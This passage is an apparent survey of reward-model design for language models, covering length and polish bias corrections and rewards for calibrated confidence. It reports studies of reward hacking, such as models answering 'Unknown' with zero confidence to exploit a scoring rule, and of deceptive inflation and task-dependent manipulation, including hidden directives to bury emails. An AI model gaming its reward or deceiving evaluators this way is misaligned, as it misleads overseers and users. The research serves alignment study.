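A developer can show the reward model two answers that differ in only one property, instead of penalizing a feature directly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes prompts for making such pairs. One prompt is for rewriting an answer so that it touches on many aspects without detail. Another is for making the vague version concrete again by covering one aspect in more depth, at roughly the same length. If the reward model scores the vague version higher, length can't be the main reason.

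*DynaCF* (2026) turns the comparison into a measurement. It takes the answer that raters chose, neutralises surface properties such as formatting or tone while keeping the content, and records how far its lead over the rejected answer moves:

change = |(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − (r(rewritten) − r(rejected))|

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.4, the rejected answer 1.6, and a rewritten version of the chosen answer 1.3. Substituting the rewrite lowers the lead over the rejected answer by 1.1, from 0.8 to −0.3. This flips the preference, so the original lead depended on presentation.

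Such pairs are less reliable when the rewriting changes more than intended. Removing jargon may also lengthen an answer, and adding a missing fact may also make it sound more authoritative. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) acknowledges this problem and adds pairs labelled as ties. Each pair consists of two answers to one question, attached to an unrelated question, and the reward model is trained to rate them equally. It should then give no credit for features such as bullet points when the content is irrelevant.

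A required ranking covers more than two cases at once. For hedging, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

When a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model should score highest for "Canberra", then for "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra", then for "I'm not sure, but I think it's Sydney", and lowest for "Sydney" with no hedge.

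The ranking doesn't set the gaps between the scores, which determine when a model scores higher by hedging. For example, a flat answer might score 3 if right and 0 if wrong, and a hedged one 2 if right and 1 if wrong. If the model has a probability p of being right, a flat answer scores 3p on average and a hedged one 1 + p, so hedging scores higher when p is below 50%. Raising the 2 to 2.9 keeps the ranking the same but moves that threshold to about 91%. A developer who specifies only the order could end up with a model that hedges nearly everything or one that hedges only its guesses.

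### Written criteria for a judge

When a property is easier to describe than to count, a developer can write a criterion and have a person or another model apply it. *Machine Bullshit*, for instance, defines empty rhetoric as fluent, superficially persuasive text that offers no actionable or factual insight. "This car combines style, charm and adventure" would meet that definition, while "This car seats five" would not.

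People often disagree when they apply such criteria. In the same study, human agreement on the different kinds of bullshit ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge matched the majority verdict 70 to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of the people agreed.

Akbulut and colleagues found a similar gap with their eight cues. Their judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled, but only 57.3% accurate on a harder set that included many borderline cases. The cue rates they measured therefore depend partly on how the judge classifies borderline cases. If a judge like this supplied the reward, training could push answers towards these cases, where it is least reliable.

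*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* gives a reason to expect such cases. "You promised to give it to me!" may be an attempt to make someone feel guilty or an ordinary reminder, and readers can't tell which from the words alone.

### Features that carry some information

Some features that raters reward can reflect real quality. A longer answer may contain more information, and a confident answer from a capable model may be more likely to be right. A specification that treats such features as worthless can do damage.

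Suppose 60 of 100 long answers are correct and 40 of 100 short ones are. A perfect reward model gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one, so long answers average 0.6 and short ones 0.4. The reward is correlated with length even though the model doesn't reward length itself. A developer could make the averages equal by subtracting 0.2 from every long answer, but a correct long answer would then score 0.8 and a correct short one 1.0.

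Fein and colleagues therefore aim for the narrower goal that length should not affect the reward when correctness is held fixed. They find that some newer reward models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, overcorrect and penalise verbosity.

The narrower target is easy to state for an arithmetic problem with one right answer. For medical advice, a fuller list of side effects makes an answer better, so a developer also has to hold the useful content fixed, which requires someone to judge what is useful. If a reward model can't tell which answers are right, removing length's influence on the reward also removes a real clue to correctness. But that clue loses its value under training, because a policy can add words without adding anything correct.

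### What a score on one answer leaves out

All these specifications can score a single answer, but some kinds of manipulation can't be detected from the answer alone. In the shopping experiment, "this phone supports 5G" was honest or deceptive depending on product data that the shopper couldn't see. A judge given only the information the shopper had would have to score the sentence the same in both cases.

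*When Your AIs Deceive You* defines the resulting risk formally. A policy shows "deceptive inflation" relative to a reference policy if evaluators overestimate its results by more on average and it also earns a higher return based on what they observe. When evaluators see only part of what happens, RLHF can favour a policy that isn't truly optimal. If it does, and the truly optimal policy isn't one it favours, then the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, excessive effort to justify itself, or both.

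True statements can also mislead through what they leave out or emphasise. Shi and colleagues examined 50 benchmarks and found that all of them tested for fabrication, nine tested for omission and only three touched on misleading framing. A developer who relies on such tests could see fabrication fall without knowing whether the model now misleads through selective truths instead.

Carroll and colleagues note that a recommender system can't make someone addicted in a single step, but could do so over many steps that are each harmless by themselves. A score for one reply would miss this gradual effect, and so would a check made before the user acts on the model's advice.

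Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons of how often they changed their beliefs or acted on them. The comparisons pooled all the conditions, including the cards, so they don't isolate reactions to manipulation, but they suggest that results from one country's users may not hold elsewhere.

### Why one setting is not enough

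A model's record in one task may also be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six settings. In one, a seller answered a buyer's factual questions about a product that might have defects. In others, models bargained over tokens, argued the false side of a debate, shared a common fund, or sat on a committee while secretly favouring one candidate. The researchers varied how far the instructions permitted manipulation, how strong the incentive was, and how much the model needed manipulation to succeed.

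They ranked the models from most to least manipulative in each of these five settings. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, close to zero, and the rankings from the debate and sales tasks were negatively correlated (−0.54).

The causes of manipulation also differed. In sales, debate and committee work, where a model could distort the facts, manipulation depended most on how much the model needed it. In bargaining and the common fund, where a model could misrepresent or exploit its own future actions, it depended more on incentives or instructions. Zaman and colleagues then tested a sixth setting, in which a model sorted a user's email under a hidden directive to bury certain topics. They registered a prediction beforehand that instructions would matter most, and the results confirmed it.

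The near-zero correlation is less conclusive than it looks, because rankings of only six models are noisy and each setting had its own measure. In the common fund, "manipulation" meant contributing few tokens, which may be selfish without being deceptive. Still, Claude Opus 4.7 almost never buried an email, even when its instructions allowed it, but ranked in the middle of the group in sales, debate and committee work. An evaluator who tested it only on email could easily conclude that it doesn't manipulate.

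## How can a reward model be kept from paying for length and polish?

Length is the easiest spurious feature to measure, because a program can count tokens, and many early attempts to correct reward models focused on it. Polish is harder to correct for, because a list, a technical term or a broad overview can make an answer better or only make it look better. A developer therefore needs evidence of what readers prefer before deciding how much to reduce the reward for these features.

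### How length gets into the reward

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three sets of comparisons then in common use. Human raters comparing answers to web questions chose the longer one 55.7% of the time. The longer answer won 59.6% of the time in technical answers ranked by users' upvotes, and 63.1% of the time in dialogues with machine-made labels. These preferences for length were mild, but the reward models trained on the comparisons favoured length strongly. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged between 0.55 and 0.72.

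To find out why, the group followed each pair through training. On most pairs, the reward model never became confident about which answer was better. When it did, it had usually picked the longer one, including in most of its confident mistakes. A small number of easy pairs may therefore teach the model a rule that it then applies everywhere.

PPO then exploited the rule, and average answers to the web questions grew from 100 tokens to 230. When Singhal and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained for the web questions, 27% for the dialogues and 53% for the technical answers.

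Another experiment used no reward model and rewarded the policy only for getting close to a target length. AI judges standing in for people preferred the results to the starting model's answers 56% of the time on web questions, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward did slightly better than the learned one. The judges may have favoured length, but that can't fully explain the results. On web questions and dialogues, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than the length-only reward did, but the judges liked it less.

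One remedy is to balance the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often. This worked well for the technical answers, where the trained policy wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257 and the judges preferred its answers 57% of the time. On web questions, balancing left the reward model only slightly better than chance at predicting raters' choices. On the dialogues, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Most later methods changed the reward instead of the data.

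### A fixed charge per token

The simplest correction is the penalty described earlier, with length as the feature. Suppose a reward model scores a 400-token answer at 4.2 and a 150-token answer at 3.0, and that across many answers its scores rise by 0.006 per token. A developer who treats that whole slope as bias subtracts 2.4 from the long answer and 0.9 from the short one. The corrected scores are 1.8 and 2.1, so the short answer now ranks higher.

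| Charge per token | 400-token answer | 150-token answer | Lead of the long answer | Predicted chance that raters prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 0.003 | 3.0 | 2.55 | 0.45 | 61% |
| 0.006 | 1.8 | 2.1 | −0.3 | 43% |

Now suppose that half of the slope reflects real content, because longer answers in this data tended to include more of what the user needed. The correct length penalty is then 0.003, and the long answer should score 0.45 higher than the short one. Penalizing the full slope overcorrects and trains the policy to leave out useful material. In this example, the two answers swap rank at a penalty of 0.0048, which is 80% of the slope. The developer therefore needs to know whether more or less than a fifth of the slope reflects real content, and can't determine this from the scores alone.

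In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) distinguish two causes of overcorrection. Scaling the correction down solves the problem if it is simply too large, but generally not if it removes a part of the feature being corrected that carried real information. For example, an extra 250 tokens may be padding in reply to one prompt and necessary steps in reply to another, so a single length penalty will be too low for the first or too high for the second.

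Early tests of the penalty gave mixed results. Singhal and colleagues scaled the penalty to the spread of rewards in each batch. On two of their three datasets, training failed to raise the reward. On the third, a set of dialogues, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72, but the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's only 44% of the time.

A fixed length penalty also affects reward models differently, because their scores have different scales. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, subtracted 0.001 per character from the scores of 33 reward models. Accuracy usually improved, but the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.29 to 0.21. The penalty had little effect on some models and caused others to score short answers higher. Lamparth and colleagues later measured the side effects that a penalty can have on properties other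 than length.

### Giving length a model or a score of its own

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to keep length out of the reward during reward model training. The researchers trained two models together and multiplied their outputs to predict the raters' choices, a technique called a product of experts. The main expert had 7 billion parameters. The "bias-only" expert had 560 million and a higher learning rate, and the researchers added random noise to its input to obscure the meaning of the text. If the small model can already predict a choice from a crude cue such as length, the combined prediction improves less when the main expert also learns that cue. PPO then uses the main expert alone as the reward model.

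This approach needs no estimate of how much length is worth. But it depends on the small model learning length and little else, which the training does not guarantee. If a simple cue is also a good sign of quality, the small model may learn that too, in which case the policy gets no credit for it.

On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, a policy based on the Alpaca model wrote answers about 15% shorter on average when trained with the new reward than with an ordinary one, though they were still about 14% longer than before reinforcement learning. Human evaluators preferred its answers to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time, counting ties as half. The correlation between length and reward fell for all three base models that Shen and colleagues tried, but for one it fell only from 0.26 to 0.24. They wrote that the method reduces length bias but does not necessarily eliminate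 it.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, replaced the second network with a second output on the same one. Their reward model has a quality head and a length head, each of which produces a score, and training fits the sum of the two scores to the raters' choices. Another term in the loss pushes the heads apart:

extra loss = |corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length) + |overlap between the heads|

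The first part penalises any correlation between the quality score and length, and the second rewards a strong correlation between the length score and length. The overlap is the product of the two heads' weight vectors, which is zero when the heads use unrelated directions in the network's activations. The developer discards the length head before reinforcement learning. In the example above, the 1.2-point lead might split into 0.9 for length and 0.3 for quality, and the policy would be trained only on the 0.3.

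Overall accuracy was 69.2%, close to the 70.1% of an ordinary reward model. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on pairs where raters had chosen the longer answer, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% where they had chosen the shorter one. These figures imply that the quality score still favoured the longer answer in about 73% of test pairs, down from 78% for the ordinary model but above the raters' 66%. Yet the score's measured correlation with length was close to zero, possibly because the extra loss measures correlation across answers to many different prompts. That loss can be low even if the score still favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

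The policies trained with ODIN did improve. Because judges favour long answers too, Chen and colleagues compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths. When GPT-4 judged the answers, ODIN's policies did better at every average length from 210 tokens up, even though the ordinary reward model had length penalties, limits on extreme rewards and a larger tuning budget. In a small study with eight students, participants also preferred answers from ODIN's policies to those from policies trained with a length penalty.

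### Fitting the curve

Huang and colleagues correct the reward model's scores without changing the model itself. They plot each answer's score against its length and fit a curve through the points. At each length, they fit a short straight line that gives the most weight to answers of similar length. The curve shows the typical score at each length, and they subtract it from the original score so that each answer is compared with others of about the same length. If the curve is at 3.6 for 400 tokens and 2.5 for 150, the two answers in the example go from 4.2 and 3.0 to 0.6 and 0.5. Calibrating 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

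The method makes two main assumptions. The first is that the bias depends only on length and changes gradually with it. The second is that the true difference in quality between two answers averages zero whatever their lengths. If long answers in the data really are better, part of the curve's rise reflects quality, and calibration removes that part too. Using a flexible curve avoids the need to choose λ but still doesn't separate content from padding.

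On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one is known to be better, calibration reduced the average correlation between length and score to 0.02. Applying it after a plain penalty raised accuracy by 3.1 points on average across the 33 reward models, and the largest drop for any model was about one point. Models with little length bias changed least. The procedure also works for some kinds of polish. When Huang and colleagues fitted the curve to the number of headings, lists and bold phrases instead of length, accuracy rose by 1.9 points.

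They then used the calibrated scores to choose the best and worst of five answers to each prompt and trained policies on these pairs with DPO. For one combination based on Llama 3, the win rate was 41.0% with the original scores, 48.4% with a plain penalty and 50.5% with the fitted curve, so most of the gain came from the penalty alone. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 judges the answers and a statistical adjustment removes the effect of length. This makes it a natural test for a length correction, but it may also penalise a policy less than real users would for leaving out useful detail. Lamparth and colleagues later re-tested the calibration by selecting among answers to the same prompt, and it sometimes failed.

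Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, put a fitted curve into the training of the reward model itself. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model and let it acquire its length bias.
2. Train a small second network that sees only the number of tokens in an answer, and adjust it until its output correlates as closely as possible with the reward.
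3. Continue training the reward model on the raters' choices while penalising any correlation with the small network's output. The two networks take turns every eight steps, so the curve keeps up as the bias changes.

The reward rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off, and in some cases it fell slightly for the longest answers. A constant penalty per token suits such a reward model badly. If the length bonus stops growing at 100 tokens, the 400-token and 150-token answers in the example receive the same bonus and need no correction relative to each other, but a penalty of 0.006 per token would still take 1.5 points more from the longer answer.

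Zhao and colleagues compared their method with a plain penalty and ODIN on Anthropic's data, in which raters chose the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. The table below shows the results for reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is approximate and calculated from the others.

| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy where raters chose the longer answer | Accuracy where they chose the shorter | How often it picks the longer answer |
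|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 63% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |

FiMi-RM has the lowest overall accuracy of the four, though only by a fraction of a point. But it picks the longer answer about as often as the raters did, while the others still pick it more often. A developer who chose by accuracy alone would keep more of the length bias, because picking the longer answer is right more than half the time on this data.

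FiMi-RM also did best when Zhao and colleagues used the reward models to guide a policy. With best-of-8 selection, its length-controlled win rate was 72.6%, against 71.4% for ODIN and 68.3% for the ordinary reward model. With DPO, its win rate was 62.2%, against 58.9% for ODIN, and its answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 244. They did not test PPO, which puts more sustained pressure on a reward model.

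They also acknowledge that the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero, since some prompts ask for detailed answers. In 2025, Bu and colleagues proposed a method that first analyses the prompt and then adjusts the reward to suit it.

### Five kinds of polish

A developer can find out how much length or polish people want by showing them pairs of answers that differ in little else. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does this for five features: length, structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness (many general claims in place of a few specific ones). For example, a plain answer about exercise mentions healthy blood pressure, while the version with jargon refers to "hemodynamic homeostasis".

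To make each pair, the researchers had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to add the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original answer, because rewriting can change other things too. GPT-4o has edited both versions, so the feature should be the main difference between them.

There were 100 questions for each feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Judging vagueness needed technical knowledge, so three of the paper's authors did it. The researchers then compared the human choices with those of four open reward models, using two measures. *Skew* is how often a model scores the version with the added feature higher. *Miscalibration* is how often its choice differs from the human majority's on the same pair.

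A reward model should ideally favour a feature as often as people do, not in 50% of pairs. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs and the reward models in 60.1%. For jargon, the rates were 20.9% and 47.5%. The reward models preferred lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people did so at about the same rate. A developer who saw only the 89.5% might have tried to remove a preference that readers share. The reward models also chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, whereas commercial language models used as judges chose them in 75 to 85% of pairs, against about 50% for people.

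The reward models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of pairs across the five features, and on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon. Some of this disagreement probably came from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train all four models, raters chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. The imbalance for jargon, like that for length, was much smaller than the reward models' error.

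### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

The researchers then used the same kind of rewriting to correct the reward models, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the rejected answer, and left the chosen answer as the preferred one. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature were enough to shift the models' preferences. For structure and jargon, the researchers also included 250 ordinary examples so that the training data wouldn't drift too far from normal conversation.

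Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. The gains were uneven, as these changes in percentage points show:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
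| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. For structure and sycophancy, the point estimates got worse, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection. The models initially favoured lists about as much as people did and flattery slightly less, so training them to score both lower moved them away from human preferences. The new pairs made this likely because the answer with the feature was always labelled worse, whether or not readers would have wanted that feature.

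The result for length shows why skew alone is a weak test. The models now chose the longer answer less often, closer to the human rate, but hardly improved at telling which long answers people preferred. Two judges can each choose the longer answer in 34 of 100 pairs and still disagree on 68, if they never choose it in the same pair.

People's judgments on length were also the least consistent of the five features. Based on the agreement rates in the paper, all three judges agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs, compared with 57% of the vagueness pairs. A reward model can't match the majority very reliably when the majority is usually two against one. With 100 pairs per feature, the study could also easily miss a modest improvement.

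Retraining on length, jargon and vagueness together worked about as well as retraining on each alone. Skew fell to 45.2% for length, about 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness. Accuracy on RewardBench fell by about 0.9% on average, whereas retraining on single features left it essentially unchanged. The researchers call that benchmark a coarse measure of usefulness, and they did not train a policy on the corrected reward models. Their questions were all in English and answered in a single turn, so the results provide little evidence about polish that builds up over a conversation.

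## How can a reward make stated confidence match what the model knows?

A model's stated confidence should match how often it is correct, which a developer can measure on questions with known answers. If a model says it is 90% sure of each of 100 answers and 60 of them are correct, its stated confidence is 30 percentage points too high. The developer can therefore reward the model for stating the right level of confidence without relying on raters' tastes.

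Researchers usually summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by stated confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The model above has an ECE of 0.30. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says "60%" has an ECE of zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help readers tell correct answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which here measures how well stated confidence separates the two (0.5 is no better than guessing).

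### Reward models favour a high number

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, showed that reward models can push policies towards overconfidence. They gave reward models the same answer twice, once with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and once with 0 to 3. The models consistently scored the confident version higher, whether people had chosen or rejected the answer. When the researchers attached the high number to the rejected answer and the low number to the chosen one, the models scored the rejected answer above the chosen one far more often than they had without the numbers.

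The group also compared two language models before and after preference training, one with PPO and the other with DPO. On common-sense questions, the models gave a wide range of confidence scores before this training and mostly gave scores near the top of the scale after it.

The preference for confident answers probably comes from human raters. Lamparth and colleagues cite studies in which raters marked down expressions of uncertainty and missed more factual errors in assertive text. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge, and they used probes to reduce this drop.

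### Two corrections that need no answer key

Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on existing preference pairs. The researchers attach a random high or low confidence score to each answer and minimise:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log sigmoid(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The reward model learns to give higher scores to high confidence on answers that people chose and to low confidence on answers they rejected. Ordinary PPO then trains the language model using scores from the retrained reward model.

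The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during PPO. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores what remains as r, and compares r with a running average of recent scores:

new reward = r + 2 × (r − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 1.0. An answer that scores 1.5 then earns 1.9 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.1 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 0.5 earns more at low confidence, with 0.9 at 10% and 0.1 at 90%.

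The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that answered common-sense questions without reasoning first.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Calibration error fell without a loss of accuracy, and scores on a general conversation benchmark barely changed. But the AUROC stayed close to 0.5, so the model had learned to state lower confidence on average without getting better at recognising its mistakes. On school mathematics problems, again without reasoning, the PPO-C model answered about 10% correctly and still had an ECE of 0.80, which suggests an average confidence of around 90%.

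The formulas help explain this, because neither contains a probability of being right. In PPO-C, the adjustment changes linearly with the stated confidence, so the reward is highest at 100% for answers that score above average and at 0% for the rest, never at a value in between such as 60%. Most later methods replaced the preference score with a check of whether the answer is right.

### Proper scoring rules

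A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what happened. The rule is *proper* if stating the true probability gives the best average score. The best-known example is the Brier score, published in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not).

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built this rule into reinforcement learning. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns:

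reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model states q = 0.6, it earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36.

| Stated confidence | Average RLCR reward | Average reward for correctness alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.27 | 0.60 |
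| 60% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.60 |

A plain correctness reward pays the same whatever confidence the model states, so it gives the model no reason to report doubt. RLCR pays most for the honest figure. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average works out as:

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when q = p, leaving an expected reward of p². An honest report therefore still gets a higher expected reward when the answer is more likely to be correct, rising from 0.36 at a 60% chance to 0.81 at a 90% chance. The model can't raise its expected reward by choosing a worse answer whose failure is easier to predict.

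### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on questions that require facts from several passages. They removed one or both of the necessary passages from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The model reasoned, answered, wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty, and then stated its confidence as a number. They also tested the trained model on six datasets it had not trained on, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

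| Model | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the trained task, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other tasks, the correctness reward made calibration worse than before training, while RLCR roughly halved the original error. An ECE of 0.21 is still large, and on unfamiliar tasks the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

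Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. The model trained for correctness lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34 when asked to analyse its uncertainty. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip the analysis, which shortened its output by more than half.

A second run, on mathematics problems, gave similar results on the trained task, with accuracy of 72.7% against 72.9% and an ECE of 0.10 against 0.26. Adding a warm-up on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR improved calibration further but lowered accuracy on other tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%.

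### When a wrong answer pays better

A proper scoring rule can still reward wrong answers, because a model can always be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this *confidence reward hacking* in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

The logarithmic score is another proper rule. Added to the correctness reward with equal weight, it gives 1 + ln(q) for a right answer stated with confidence q and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If a model has a 60% chance of being right and reports 60% confidence, its average reward is 0.6 × (1 − 0.51) + 0.4 × (−0.92), or about −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence gets a higher reward, ln(1) = 0. The table gives the average reward for honest reporting under several rules. The deliberately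 wrong answer gets 0 under all of them.

| Reward | 30% chance of being right | 60% chance | 90% chance | Giving up pays when the chance is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 | never |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 50% |
| Correctness + log score | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 | about 65% |
| Brier alone | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 | 100% |

Tan and colleagues set out three conditions for a reward that a model can't exploit in this way:

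1. Higher stated confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
2. Whatever the chance of being right, stating that chance earns the highest average reward.
3. The average reward for honest reporting rises with the chance of being right.

The third condition is easy to check once the other two hold. Under honest reporting, the benefit of a slightly better chance of being right equals the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers at that confidence. This gap is smallest at zero confidence, so a developer only has to confirm that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one there. In RLCR both earn 0, so it passes. With the Brier term doubled, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0, so it fails. The log score also fails, because the right answer's reward falls without limit as confidence approaches zero. Damani and colleagues had already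 ruled out the log score because it is unbounded, but the doubled Brier score is bounded and still fails, so the weight on calibration matters too.

Tan and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each reward. The first three columns below show accuracy by difficulty on passage questions like those used for RLCR, and the last shows accuracy on medium-difficulty problems from DeepMath, a mathematics dataset.

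| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 39.4% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 38.0% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier score, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as expected from the 50% threshold. By the end of training, a model with a hackable reward might answer "Unknown" with confidence 0. On another mathematics dataset, BigMath, the same score did almost no harm, so a developer who tested it only there could conclude that it was safe.

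The conditions remove the incentive to fail, but they don't guarantee that training will go well. One reward that met all three still cut accuracy on the medium DeepMath problems from 39.4% to 22.6%. Conversely, the log score caused no visible hacking when the researchers reduced its weight to about 0.19. At that weight, the model has an incentive to give up only when its chance of being right is below about 1.3%.

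Declining to answer is sometimes the right response, for instance when the evidence is missing. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, make this an explicit option with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, and an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.2. At λ = 3 the threshold is 75%, and the same answer has an expected reward of −0.6. The doubled Brier score also sets a threshold of 50%, but as a side effect that its designer may not notice. Tan and colleagues prove that combining such abstention rewards over a range of thresholds gives a reward for stated confidence that meets weak versions of their three conditions.

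### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

In theory, RLCR does not reduce accuracy, because the highest reward goes to the most accurate answer, stated with confidence that matches its chance of being correct. But several groups found that it did reduce accuracy when they trained other models. They include Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, and Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*.

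| Source | Model and task | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, 2024 AIME competition | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, code | 58.1% | 55.3% |

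The drop on AIME looks large because the competition has only 30 problems, and it amounts to about two of them. Fan and colleagues averaged their figures over three training runs and several test sets, so a drop of two or three points is the better estimate for Qwen3-8B.

Ma and colleagues attribute the tradeoff between accuracy and calibration to conflicting updates. When a model is overconfident and its confidence tends to rise with its accuracy, updates that make right answers more likely also raise its confidence, and updates that lower its confidence also make right answers less likely. The theorem behind RLCR describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach.

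DCPO gives the answer and the stated confidence separate rewards and applies each only to its own part of the text. A correct answer gets a reward of 1. The confidence reward increases as the stated confidence approaches a target, which combines the correctness of that answer with the share of correct answers in the group sampled for the same question. Across five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an expected calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR.

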